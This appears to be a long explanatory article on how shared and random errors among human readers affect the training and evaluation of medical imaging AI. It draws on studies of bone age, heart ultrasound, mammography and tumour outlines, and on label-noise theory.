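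The margin over the second labeller was only 0.03 mm, and the mean distances were almost equal, at 0.46 mm for the network and 0.47 mm for the labeller. Rare large failures affect a mean more than a median, and a senior radiologist who inspected the tracings found that the network had lost more than a third of the canal in 3 of 300 cases. Of the 1,200 human tracings, 29 strayed outside the canal at a few points.

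Järnstedt and colleagues also report a comparison whose design favours the network. For each canal, they took the largest distance between any two radiologists' tracings (median 0.77 mm) and the largest distance between the network's tracing and any radiologist's (median 0.74 mm). Four radiologists form six pairs, while the network forms only four pairs with them, and the largest of six distances tends to exceed the largest of four even if all the tracings are equally good.

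The network's tracings were closest to the second labeller's, even though another person supplied nine tenths of the labels and the network should have kept many of that person's habits. This is weak evidence against inherited habits, because the distance between its tracings and a reader's also includes that reader's slips, and the second labeller may have been steadier.

Bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, provides a test with ordinary hospital labels. Radiologists estimate it by comparing an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of typical hands. David Larson of Stanford University and his colleagues trained networks on up to 12,611 X-rays, using the bone age in each child's clinical report as the label. For 200 test X-rays, the reference was the average of the bone age in the clinical report and three expert reviewers' estimates. According to Ridley (2017), in *Deep learning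 shows promise for bone age assessment*, Larson said that the best network did better than the clinical reports and one of the reviewers, and did not differ significantly from the other two. The training labels also came from clinical reports, so the network had outperformed its labellers as a group, though not every expert.

Training on more images reduced the network's error, but with diminishing returns. Ridley gives a typical error of 1.08 years after training on 1,558 images, 0.78 years with 6,295 and 0.73 years with 12,611. On average, the network's estimates were neither higher nor lower than the reviewers', but this comparison would not reveal an error they shared, such as rating every hand half a year too old.

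The Radiological Society of North America later used these X-rays in a competition and obtained six independent ratings for each of 200 test images. Martin, Calder and colleagues tested version 3 of BoneXpert, a commercial program, on this set in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (2022). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the program. They had trained it on the competition's images and several other collections, mostly with one rating per image. Its typical difference from the average of the six raters was 0.45 years, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.68 years.

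The average of six ratings still contains some noise, which makes the program look less accurate than it is. Martin and colleagues put this noise at 0.31 years and remove it by subtracting squares: √(0.45² − 0.31²) = 0.33 years, or about half of a single rater's error. (Dividing 0.68 by √6 gives 0.28 rather than 0.31, which would raise the result to 0.35.)

They can call the result the program's true error because they define a child's true bone age as the average rating of very many experts, which makes the experts' shared error zero. The definition is reasonable for a scale based on comparison with an atlas, but doctors also use bone age to predict a child's adult height. If experts consistently misjudged a certain kind of hand, the predicted heights could be wrong while the program's calculated error stayed at 0.33 years.

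In one training collection, from Los Angeles, the program differed from the raters by 0.75 years for African-American girls and 0.48 years for white girls. The ratings cannot show whether the program or the raters are less accurate for African-American girls.

In a later trial at several American hospitals, skeletal age estimates by radiologists who had help from an AI program differed from those of a four-expert panel by an average of 5.36 months, compared with 5.95 months for radiologists without it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*. These figures do not show how the program would have done alone.

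### When the judge sees the first reading

A much larger experiment used heart ultrasound, although the readers in it were not the model's own labellers. The measurement was the ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that leaves with each beat. Sonographers usually measure this by tracing the ventricle by hand, and a cardiologist checks the tracing.

In 2020, Stanford researchers introduced EchoNet-Dynamic, a program trained on measurements from routine care to estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos. On Stanford test videos, its estimates differed from the original human measurements by 4.1 percentage points on average, which includes noise in the human measurements as well as the program's error. Five experts then examined the 40 videos with the largest disagreements, without knowing which estimate came from the program. A majority preferred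 the program's estimate for 17 videos and the original one for 23.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested a model of the same design at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The model had been trained on 144,184 videos from Stanford. The researchers randomly assigned 3,495 ultrasound studies to a first reading by either the model or one of 25 sonographers. A cardiologist then saw the tracing and could adjust it. Cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the studies first read by the model and 27.2% of those first read by a sonographer. When asked whether the model or a sonographer had made the first reading, they answered correctly for 32% of studies, wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest.

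The model's training videos came from a different hospital, so the trial shows that it outperformed experienced sonographers, but not the ones who labelled those videos. It had no advantage in the 648 studies with poor image quality, where the average change was 4.2 points for the model and 4.3 for the sonographers.

A cardiologist who sees a first reading tends to stay near it, an effect called anchoring. The cardiologists' final readings differed from the first readings by an average of 2.8 points in the model's group and 3.8 in the sonographers'. They differed about twice as much, by 6.3 and 7.2 points, from the cardiologist's report in the patient's original record. In the view of He and colleagues, this contrast is a sign of anchoring. Since anchoring affected both groups, it does not explain why cardiologists changed the model's readings less often. But it can lead them to approve an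 inaccurate reading.

The comparison with the original report is less vulnerable to anchoring, and the model's group did better on it too. But that report was another cardiologist's reading of the same ultrasound study. If cardiologists tend to overestimate the ejection fraction of some kinds of heart, a model that overestimates it by the same amount will need fewer corrections than one that measures it correctly.

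The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* concludes that automated estimates of ejection fraction consistently approach expert accuracy, particularly when the heart's pumping is moderately or severely impaired. It also notes that most of the models come from retrospective datasets.

### Why a consensus reference cannot detect shared error

Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture. On 80 of these, 90% of readers see it. On the other 20, the fracture is faint and only 30% of readers see it. On each of the 900 normal X-rays, 5% of readers wrongly report a fracture. A majority vote of a very large panel would mark only the 80 clear fractures.

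The table shows how a typical reader and two models score against both the truth and this majority vote. The first model has learned the vote exactly, and the second finds every fracture with no false alarms.

| | Sensitivity, against the truth | Specificity, against the truth | Sensitivity, against the vote | Specificity, against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reader | 78% | 95% | 90% | 94.5% |
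| Model with the majority view | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model that finds every fracture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

The model that matches the majority view scores 100% against the vote, although it misses a fifth of the fractures. It would still score 100% if there were 200 faint fractures instead of 20. The better model comes second because its 20 additional correct findings count as false alarms. The typical reader also loses marks for the faint fractures they see.

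A model that beats single readers against such a reference therefore has less reader noise than they do. Errors that the model shares with the reference are counted as correct, so the comparison cannot measure them. Against a real panel of three or four readers, the model would score below 100%, but the shortfall would come from the panel's own noise and would not show how many fractures the majority misses.

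Majority votes do leave out real disagreements of this kind. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays independently, then discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing. When a panel had split over a fracture, it almost always accepted the fracture after discussion, even if only one member had marked it at first. The others had overlooked it and agreed once someone pointed it out.

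Agreement between the two panels, measured from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, shows the same pattern. For fractures, it rose from 0.64 when each panel used a majority vote to 0.75 when one member's positive reading was enough. But the minority was not a better guide for every finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, agreement fell from 0.62 with majority votes to 0.43 when one positive reading was enough.

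Discussion can only recover a finding that at least one member of the panel noticed. If 30% of readers would see a fracture, a panel of three has a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% would see it, the chance is 14%. The radiologists also had no CT scans to confirm the fractures they agreed on, so better agreement may not always have meant better accuracy.

Rechecking only the cases in which a model and a reader disagree has a similar limitation. Martin and colleagues took 8,250 X-rays from Tübingen in Germany and selected 121 on which BoneXpert and the original rater differed by at least 1.8 years. Three raters then reassessed these without knowing the earlier results. BoneXpert was more than 1.5 years from their average in 6 cases, and the original rater in 72. This is good evidence that the program makes fewer large errors than a single rater. But where the program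 and the original rater had made the same mistake, they agreed, so the X-ray was not rechecked. The Stanford researchers selected the 40 heart videos for their review in the same way.

### What more expert judges add

The judges in the brain tumour study knew more than the technicians who labelled the images, so they could in principle notice errors that all the technicians made. A training programme had taught the technicians detailed rules for separating tumour from other bright tissue. If one of those rules were slightly wrong, it would affect most of their outlines and the network's too. A neuroradiologist who had never learned the rule might notice the mistake.

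Such judges can detect only the part of the shared error that they don't make themselves. Suppose that reader noise is 4 ml, as in the earlier invented example, and that technicians as a group outline every tumour 3 ml too small. Suppose the judges are neuroradiologists who, working from the same scans, would outline it 2 ml too small. A network that has removed all the noise is then 3 ml from the truth but only 1 ml from the judges' view, so they can detect only 1 ml of the 3 ml shared error. A typical technician is 5 ml from the truth and √(1² + 4²), or 4.1 ml, from the judges' view.

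Even that 1 ml cancels out when the judges' results are used only to compare the network with the technicians. The technician's squared error exceeds the network's by 16, the variance of the noise, whether the standard is the judges' view (17 against 1) or the truth (25 against 9). The part of the shared error that the judges can see lowers both scores by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

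In the real study, the gap was 0.34 points, and the network scored 2.69 points below a perfect 10. Errors the technicians shared could account for some of that shortfall, but so could the network's own failures and the judges' strictness. The scores do not show how much each contributed.

The scores are also limited to what MRI shows, because Mitchell and colleagues asked the judges to rate how well each outline matched the visible tumour. They acknowledge that the exact border of a diffuse brain tumour is very hard to determine in a living patient. If tumour cells extend beyond the visible edge, the technicians and the network will both leave them out, and the judges will not mark either down for it. Detecting that error would require evidence from outside the scan, such as a biopsy.

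## How much of readers' error is shared, and why?

Researchers can measure how much error readers share when a biopsy or later diagnosis confirms which patients had the disease. In a large mammography dataset, pooling the readings of five radiologists improved accuracy, but much less than it would have if all the cancers had been equally easy to see. Shared errors have several causes, and using more varied readers removes only some of those causes.

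### Correlation as the measure

Suppose that two readers measure the same set of tumours. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one reader's errors give no clue to the other's, and 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly. If each reader's errors have variance σ² and every pair of readers has the same correlation, the average of k readers has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

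The formula comes from adding up the k readers' errors. The variance of the sum contains k individual variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing by k² gives the variance of the average. As k grows, the contribution of the individual variances, σ²/k, shrinks toward zero and that of the covariances approaches ρσ², so the variance of the average levels off at ρσ².

In the earlier tumour example, σ² was 25, of which shared error contributed 9. If the shared errors average to zero across tumours, ρ is 9/25, or 0.36. Even an unlimited panel is only as accurate as 1/ρ readers with independent errors, which here is fewer than three. The correlation leaves out any error that is the same on every image. If all readers outlined every tumour 3 ml too small, the formula would give the spread of the panel's errors but not the 3 ml.

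Readers don't have to talk to each other for their errors to correlate. In the earlier fracture example, a typical reader misses 10% of the 80 clear fractures and 70% of the 20 faint ones, or 22% overall. Two readers working separately both miss 1% of the clear fractures and 49% of the faint ones, or 10.6% overall. If their misses were unrelated across the whole set, they would both miss only 4.8%. Their errors on the fractures correlate at 0.34, although neither reader's answer affects the other's on any X-ray. The correlation comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard images:

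ρ = variance of e(x) across images / (ē(1 − ē))

Here e(x) is the fraction of readers who are wrong about image x, and ē is its average.

For yes-or-no findings, ρ alone does not determine where a majority vote stops improving. If 60% of readers saw the faint fractures instead of 30%, errors would still correlate at 0.11, but a large enough panel would find every fracture, because most readers would see each one.

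### How far pooling helps

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. In each reading, the radiologist had decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers knew which women had cancer, so they could compare the readings with the true diagnoses instead of with the judgment of a panel of readers. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without.

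They drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random, thousands of times, and combined their decisions in several ways. A plain majority vote caught more cancers than the best radiologist in the group, with fewer false alarms. A quorum rule, which recalls a woman when the share of votes for recall reaches a chosen level, let them choose which kind of error to reduce. Five radiologists caught 86.1% of cancers when false alarms were held near a single reader's level, and false alarms fell to 22.6% when sensitivity was held near that level instead. The gains levelled off at about nine readers.

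If all the cancers had been equally easy to see, and all the healthy breasts equally easy to clear, a simple majority of five radiologists would have caught 91% of cancers, with false alarms on 21% of the other women. Real groups of five could also reduce both kinds of error at once, but by less, and they did not quite reach either figure even when the researchers tuned the quorum to favour one kind. Differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the shortfall, because the chance that a randomly drawn group recalls a woman depends almost entirely on how many of the 101 would recall her. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from mammograms that many radiologists found hard. The shortfall's exact size is less certain, because there were few cancers. A later analysis of the same readings kept 155 mammograms, only 27 of them from women with cancer.

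The pattern was similar for skin lesions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* reports a study of 16,029 diagnoses by 102 dermatologists and other medical professionals. Combining three opinions was enough to outperform the best individual, and accuracy stopped improving at around ten opinions.

Pooling can also do worse than the best reader. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) examined when this happens, using the 101 radiologists' readings and 40 dermatologists' judgments of 108 skin lesions. Groups could beat their best member only if the members were about equally accurate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, when accuracy differed too much, it was better to rely on the best doctor, whatever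 the size of the group. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) found the same condition for groups of three chiropractors or radiologists reading images of the lower spine.

That failure comes from unequal skill, and choosing readers of similar accuracy avoids it. Images on which most readers are wrong are a different problem. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, call these "wicked" cases, and cases on which the majority is right "kind" ones. They wanted to know whether a hospital without records of accuracy could identify its best readers by how often they agree with their colleagues. If one reader is right with probability a and another with probability b, independently, they agree with probability

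ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A reader who is right 90% of the time should agree with a colleague who is right 80% of the time on 74% of images, while a reader who is right 60% of the time should agree with that colleague on 56%. The real readings followed this pattern, with a rank correlation between a reader's accuracy and their average agreement with the others of 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 for the dermatologists. Weak readers did not resemble one another, which suggests that much of their extra error was noise.

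Agreement with colleagues was linked to accuracy only in kind cases, which most readers get right. In wicked cases most readers are wrong, so a hospital that selects labellers by agreement could lose some of the few who would have found the disease.

A correct minority may still outweigh the majority if the method of pooling answers takes account of each member's confidence. Bownds (2017) reproduces the abstract of a study on searching large images, in which averaging people's confidence worked better than majority voting. The researchers suggest that this applies wherever a group's most expert members are a minority that changes from one decision to the next.

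### Cancers that an earlier screening let through

Screening programmes that use two readers provide a harder test, because they usually miss a cancer only if both readers judge the mammogram normal. In Norway, two radiologists read every screening mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting discusses any that either finds suspicious. Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020), in *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer the programme found two years later. Panels of five radiologists, who knew where each tumour had appeared, found an obvious sign of it on 22% of the earlier mammograms. Another 32% showed minor or non-specific signs, and 46% showed nothing.

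Two older reviews also included interval cancers, which are found between screenings. *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme* (Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues, 1989) examined only interval cancers. *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa, 1995) combined 49 of them with 85 cancers found at screening in Florence.

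| Review | Cancers | No sign on earlier mammogram | Minor signs | Missed | Invisible even at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovda and colleagues | 1,225 | 46% | 32% | 22% | excluded |
| Peeters and colleagues | 158 | 58% | no such category | 26% | 16% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 134 | 54% | 26% | 12% | 7% |

The reviews left out every cancer that the earlier screening caught, so these are not the percentages of all cancers that readers miss. Hindsight also makes a faint sign look more obvious than it was. Some of the Norwegian misses may not have been misses by both readers, because one of them could have flagged the image before the consensus meeting dismissed it.

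Many of the cancers with no earlier sign may have been tiny or absent at the time, and the label "normal" was correct for any that did not yet exist. In Norway, 30% of the invasive cancers with no earlier sign were of the highest grade, which tends to grow fastest, compared with 14% of the missed ones.

### Information that the image lacks

Some tumours don't show on the image. Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer, an effect called masking. *Going Beyond Conventional Mammographic Density to Discover Novel Mammogram-Based Predictors* reports that density predicts interval cancers more strongly than cancers in general, as expected if density masks tumours. In the Nijmegen review, 16% of the interval cancers were invisible on the mammogram even at diagnosis, and 83% of these were in breasts with dense tissue patterns.

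Hovda and colleagues found no difference in density between their three categories. This is weak evidence against masking, because every cancer in their review had eventually shown up on a mammogram.

If a tumour isn't visible on the image, experts and beginners have the same evidence and will usually call the image normal. Adding more readers only makes that answer look more certain.

### Search, attention and rarity

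Readers can also share an error about something plainly visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 experiment in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five slices. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

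At that rate, a panel of five would have a 60% chance of including someone who noticed the gorilla, but a majority vote would record it less than 4% of the time. A gorilla is neither a disease nor something radiologists expect to see in a lung, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five radiology studies of this effect, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice others.

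Expertise does not consistently protect readers from this. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that four of the radiologists in the experiment noticed the gorilla and none of the novices did, but according to its subtitle, expertise can increase the effect. The radiologists were all looking for nodules, just as readers in a labelling project may all be asked to look for a single disease.

The rarity of disease affects everyone who reads for a screening programme. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all cases. Fourteen radiologists shared the work, and each added case went to one of them. Six of the fourteen later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers.

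The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% versus 27%), although that difference could be due to chance. Other experiments on rare targets have found that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they seldom see. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the information needed to detect them was in the images.

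The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than how common cancer was. Laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated, not more accurate. Only one radiologist read each added case in the clinic, so the experiment can't show whether a second radiologist there would have missed the same cancers.

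A general shift towards caution can turn noise into shared error. Suppose 60% of readers would report a faint cancer in a session where half of the cases are abnormal, but only 40% would report it during routine screening. A large panel voting by majority would then find the cancer in the first setting and miss it in the second. Labels taken from routine reports reflect this caution, and recruiting more screening radiologists does not remove it.

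### Conventions and unreported findings

The minor signs in the Norwegian review illustrate how a shared convention can produce a shared error. On 392 of the earlier mammograms, the reviewers saw something at the site of the later cancer but judged that it did not necessarily justify a recall. For some of these women, they considered a recall possible but would not expect one in a screening programme. In 60% of the 392, the sign was an asymmetry, a difference between the breasts that is often harmless.

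Two well-trained radiologists who follow this convention will both pass such an image. Their decision may be reasonable, because recalling every woman with an asymmetry would cause many false alarms. But if a developer uses "not recalled" to mean "no cancer", the label is wrong for all 392 women.

What a report leaves out can have a similar effect, even when the radiologist misses nothing. Kulkarni and colleagues, citing work by Olatunji and colleagues, describe a large discrepancy between what radiologists see on an image and what they mention in the report. Radiologists usually report what matters for the immediate clinical question and tend to leave out findings that are borderline or need no action. If 95% of radiologists notice an old rib fracture but only 10% mention it, a program that extracts labels from reports will record a normal rib nine times out of ten. Asking the same radiologists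 directly about old fractures would correct most of those labels.

### Readers who have seen the same answer

An earlier report or the output of an AI tool can also lead readers to make the same errors. Kurvers and colleagues simulated this kind of influence in 2019 by making one member of each group an opinion leader, whose decisions the others matched to varying degrees. The members' individual accuracy stayed the same, but their errors became correlated.

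In a simplified case, readers working alone read 80% of images correctly, and they all see the same earlier reports, which are also correct for 80% of images. For each image, each reader copies the report with probability c and otherwise judges independently. Every reader is still right 80% of the time, but the correlation between any two readers' errors is c².

If c is 0.5 and the report is wrong, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of readers are wrong too. An unlimited panel then repeats every error in the report, so it is right about only 80% of images, the same as a single reader. If c is 0.3, only 44% of readers are wrong when the report is wrong, and an unlimited panel is right about every image. The panel repeats the report's errors when c is above 0.375.

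*Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, a mathematical study of group choices, similarly found that when simulated agents received modestly correlated evidence, a majority vote of those who decided first could be less accurate than one agent picked at random.

A widely used AI tool could anchor thousands of readers, much as first readings seemed to anchor the cardiologists in the heart ultrasound trial. Wolf and colleagues note that computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, generally leads radiologists to catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. This shifts readers in the same direction, and any false mark that most of them accept becomes part of their shared error. Developers can avoid this by hiding earlier reports and AI output from the people who label their images.

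### What a more varied pool of readers changes

Mixing readers who follow different conventions turns some shared error into noise, as with one hospital's house rule in the earlier example. How much this helps depends on where the shared error comes from. In the tumour example, the shared error had a variance of 9. Suppose 5 of this comes from limits of the scans, which affect every reader, and 4 from a convention taught at one training school. Suppose also that other schools' conventions differ independently, and that reader noise within each school has a variance of 16, as before.

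The average of sixteen readers from one school has a typical error of √(5 + 4 + 16/16), or 3.2 ml. With four readers from each of four schools, the error falls to √(5 + 4/4 + 16/16), or 2.6 ml, at the same labelling cost. With one reader from each of sixteen schools, it is 2.5 ml. Adding more schools or readers cannot bring it below √5, or 2.2 ml.

For yes-or-no findings, a new group of readers changes the majority's answer only if enough of them join. If 30% of general radiologists and 80% of bone specialists would see a faint fracture, a large mixed panel will find it by majority vote only if specialists make up more than 40% of it.

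Changes that make a group more diverse can also make its members less accurate, as Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) found in three simulation studies in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making*. Kurvers and colleagues (2019) found that groups of three whose members made similar decisions outperformed groups whose members often disagreed, because the similar readers were also better readers. Variety is useful when competent readers have learned different conventions or look for different things.

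Choosing readers with different training does not reduce the rarity effect if they all work in screening, or prevent omitted findings if they all write reports for the same purpose. Avoiding those errors requires changing the reading session or the question readers are asked. If the image lacks the necessary information, no choice of readers helps. For example, if 5% of generalists and 5% of specialists would call a mammogram with a hidden tumour abnormal, so would 5% of any mixture of the two. Correcting that label requires an outside reference.

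## What does a model do with a finding that most readers miss?

A model that has learned the reader positive rate, q(x), gives a low score to any image on which most readers miss the disease. At a threshold of one half, it calls all of these images normal, although a single reader would sometimes have found the disease. The model can still beat every reader overall, because it gains more on the images that most readers get right than it loses on the others. A lower threshold recovers some of the missed findings, but not in images that readers can't tell from healthy ones.

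### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 images show disease and all readers are equally skilled. The disease is plain on 800 images, where 90% of readers report it (q = 0.9), and subtle on 150, where 30% do (q = 0.3). On the other 50 it is practically invisible, and only 2% of readers call them abnormal (q = 0.02), the same rate at which they raise false alarms on clearly healthy images. On average, a reader reports 720 plain cases, 45 subtle ones and 1 practically invisible one, or 766 in total.

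If a model has learned these rates exactly, it finds all 800 plain cases and nothing else. If a reader's errors on different images are independent, chance moves the reader's total by about 10 in either direction, so fewer than one reader in a thousand would reach 800.

For patients with subtle disease, however, the model is worse than any reader. Their chance of a correct reading falls from 30% to zero, while overall sensitivity rises from 76.6% to 80%. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes how a single score can hide such a loss, because a label like "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct kinds of tumour, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. If the subtle cases are early cancers and the plain ones advanced, a hospital may care more about the 45 early cancers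 it no longer finds than about the 80 extra advanced ones it does.

The example also includes 9,000 images of healthy patients. On 450 of them, a harmless feature looks suspicious to 30% of readers (q = 0.3). The other 8,550 are clearly healthy, and each looks suspicious to only 2% of readers (q = 0.02). A reader raises 135 + 171 = 306 false alarms, and the model raises none.

### What voting does to the subtle cases

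A panel that votes by majority gradually misses more of the subtle cases as it grows. The table gives the average results for panels whose members read independently.

| Readers voting | Plain cases found (of 800) | Subtle cases found (of 150) | Unseen cases found (of 50) | Total found | False alarms (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 45 | 1 | 766 | 306 |
| 3 | 778 | 32 | 0 | 810 | 107 |
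| 9 | 799 | 15 | 0 | 814 | 44 |
| 25 | 800 | 3 | 0 | 803 | 8 |
| no limit | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

The total number of subtle and plain cases found peaks at about 818 with five readers. Larger panels find more plain cases but lose even more subtle ones. Overall accuracy does not reveal this decline, because false alarms fall faster than misses rise. Counting misses and false alarms together, a panel of five makes 256 errors and an unlimited panel makes 200.

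Voting before training also removes information that a model could have used. Among the 600 images with q = 0.3, about 180 get the label "abnormal" if one reader labels each image, about 59 if panels of nine vote, and only about 10 if panels of 25 vote. A model can learn to score these images above the clearly healthy ones only from those "abnormal" labels, so when there are so few, it needs many more images.

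### Lowering the threshold

If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the model flags all 600 images with a score of 0.3. It then finds 950 of the 1,000 cases and raises 450 false alarms. A reader raises 306 false alarms but finds only 766 cases.

For a fairer comparison, the developer could call a random 68% of those 600 images abnormal. The model would then raise 306 false alarms, the same as a reader. It would find 902 cases and miss 98, while each of the readers who labelled its training images misses 234.

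The model raises three more false alarms for each additional subtle case it detects. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm leads to a second scan, but may not be if it leads to surgery.

The 50 unseen cases have the same score as 8,550 healthy images. A threshold low enough to include them would label all 10,000 images abnormal, adding 171 false alarms for each unseen case. It would not help much if readers were slightly more likely to call these images abnormal. If 3% of readers did so instead of 2%, the model would need about 1,200 similar images before the difference was even twice the sampling error.

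Developers also need an outside reference to see that a lower threshold is worthwhile, because a majority vote of readers would count all 600 images as false alarms. Biopsy or follow-up of even 100 patients whose images score 0.3 would show that about a quarter have the disease.

How much the readers' errors have worsened the model's performance depends on what the images contain. If the subtle cases look exactly like the 450 suspicious healthy images, a model trained on correct labels would score all 600 at 0.25, and its developer would face the same choice between missed cases and false alarms. But if some visible detail distinguishes the two kinds, a model trained on correct labels would learn to find all 150 cases without a false alarm. Readers who overlook that detail call both kinds abnormal 30% of the time, so their labels don't teach the model to use it.

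### When do the scores keep the right order?

A threshold divides images by score, so it works well only if diseased images tend to score higher than healthy ones. Whether readers' misses disturb that order depends on how the misses are distributed.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of labelling error. In class-dependent noise, the error rate depends only on the true category, as when annotators are about equally likely to mistake a wolf for a husky in any photograph. In instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the individual image, as when people are more likely to mislabel a blurry X-ray than a sharp one.

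Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, give a formula that covers both. Let p(x) be the chance that a patient with image x has the disease, m(x) the chance that a reader misses the disease if it is there, and a(x) the chance of a false alarm if it is not. Then

q(x) = (1 − m(x)) · p(x) + a(x) · (1 − p(x))

If m and a are the same for every image, this becomes q = a + (1 − m − a)p. As long as m and a add up to less than 1, q ranks the images in the same order as p. Suppose that readers miss 60% of disease, whatever the image looks like, and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy images. An image that certainly shows disease then scores 0.40, and a certainly healthy one scores 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would find no disease, but with a threshold of 0.21 it would classify both kinds of image correctly, even though most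 of the labels on diseased images were wrong.

When readers' misses depend on what the image shows, the model can rank healthy images above diseased ones. Suppose again that a visible detail separates the subtle cases from the suspicious healthy images, but readers overlook it, and the model scores both kinds 0.3. If the healthy images looked slightly more alarming, so that 40% of readers reported them, they would score higher than the subtle cases. A threshold of 0.35 would then add 450 false alarms without recovering any subtle cases.

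For the unseen cases, m is 0.98 and a is 0.02, so they add up to 1. The formula then gives q = 0.02 whatever the value of p, so the labels contain no information about the disease. Menon and colleagues exclude such images from their theory by requiring m + a to be below 1 for every image.

A threshold of one half provably remains correct under some image-dependent noise, if readers are equally likely to err whether or not the disease is present and err less than half of the time on every image. Then a model that learns the noisy labels well enough also approaches the best possible accuracy against the truth. Its excess error against the truth is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error against the noisy labels, where ρ is the highest error rate on any image. The multiplier is 5 if ρ is 40% and 50 if ρ is 49%. The subtle cases in the worked example violate the second condition, because 70%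 of readers get them wrong.

The guarantee does not extend to thresholds other than 0.5. If a hospital wants to recall every patient whose chance of disease exceeds t, the matching threshold for q is t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t), where ρ(x) is the readers' error rate on that image. At t = 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever the error rate. At t = 0.2, it is 0.26 for an image that readers get wrong 10% of the time and 0.38 for one they get wrong 30% of the time, so no single threshold on q works for both.

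Menon and colleagues also prove that the learned scores can rank images in the same order as the true probabilities. This holds if readers make more errors the closer an image is to p = 0.5, and if a technical condition is met on how misses and false alarms change with p. They consider this pattern of errors plausible for human annotators, who have most trouble with borderline cases. They also show that the ranking can fail when errors don't follow the pattern. If the error rate is half of p, an image with p = 0.75 scores 0.56 and one with p = 0.95 scores only 0.52, so the patient who is more likely to have the disease ranks lower.

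In the theorem, an image is hard when it leaves the truth uncertain. But images are often hard for radiologists because a finding is easy to overlook. When panels discussed their disagreements about chest X-rays, members who had overlooked a fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so the image was not ambiguous. Such misses can be common even where p is close to 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the scores stay in order.

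### Experiments with damaged outlines

Researchers can test the effects of different labelling errors by corrupting the training labels of a trusted dataset in a known way, then scoring the trained model against uncorrupted test labels.

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, did this with outlines of brain tumours on MRI slices. They trained four network designs and measured how much the Dice score (overlap with the correct outlines) fell compared with training on undamaged outlines.

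| Change to the training outlines | Loss in Dice score |
|---|---|
| Random warping, mild | none measurable |
| Random warping, extreme | 4–6% |
| Constant shift of 5 pixels | about 10% |
| Constant shift of 30 pixels | about 53% for three designs, 27% for the fourth |
| Left side of every tumour removed | 5–8% |
| Random rectangle removed, always large | smaller than for the left side |
| Random rectangle removed, any size | none |

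All three kinds of cropping removed half of the tumour's area on average, so the differences between them come from how consistently the same part was missing. Warping moved points on the outline in random directions, so the average outline stayed correct, whereas a constant shift moved the average. The fourth design, which withstood the 30-pixel shift better than the others, also learned to convert images with tumours into healthy-looking ones and back. From that task it learned about the location and shape of tumours without using the outlines.

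Vorontsov and Kadoury redrew the random errors in the tumour outlines each time the network went through the training images. The network therefore saw many versions of each outline, and their errors could cancel on a single image. With single-reader labels, the network sees the same mistake on every pass and can only average it against mistakes on other images, so the experiment makes noise look easier to remove than it would be in practice. Redrawing had no effect on the constant shift or the left-side crop, which were identical every time.

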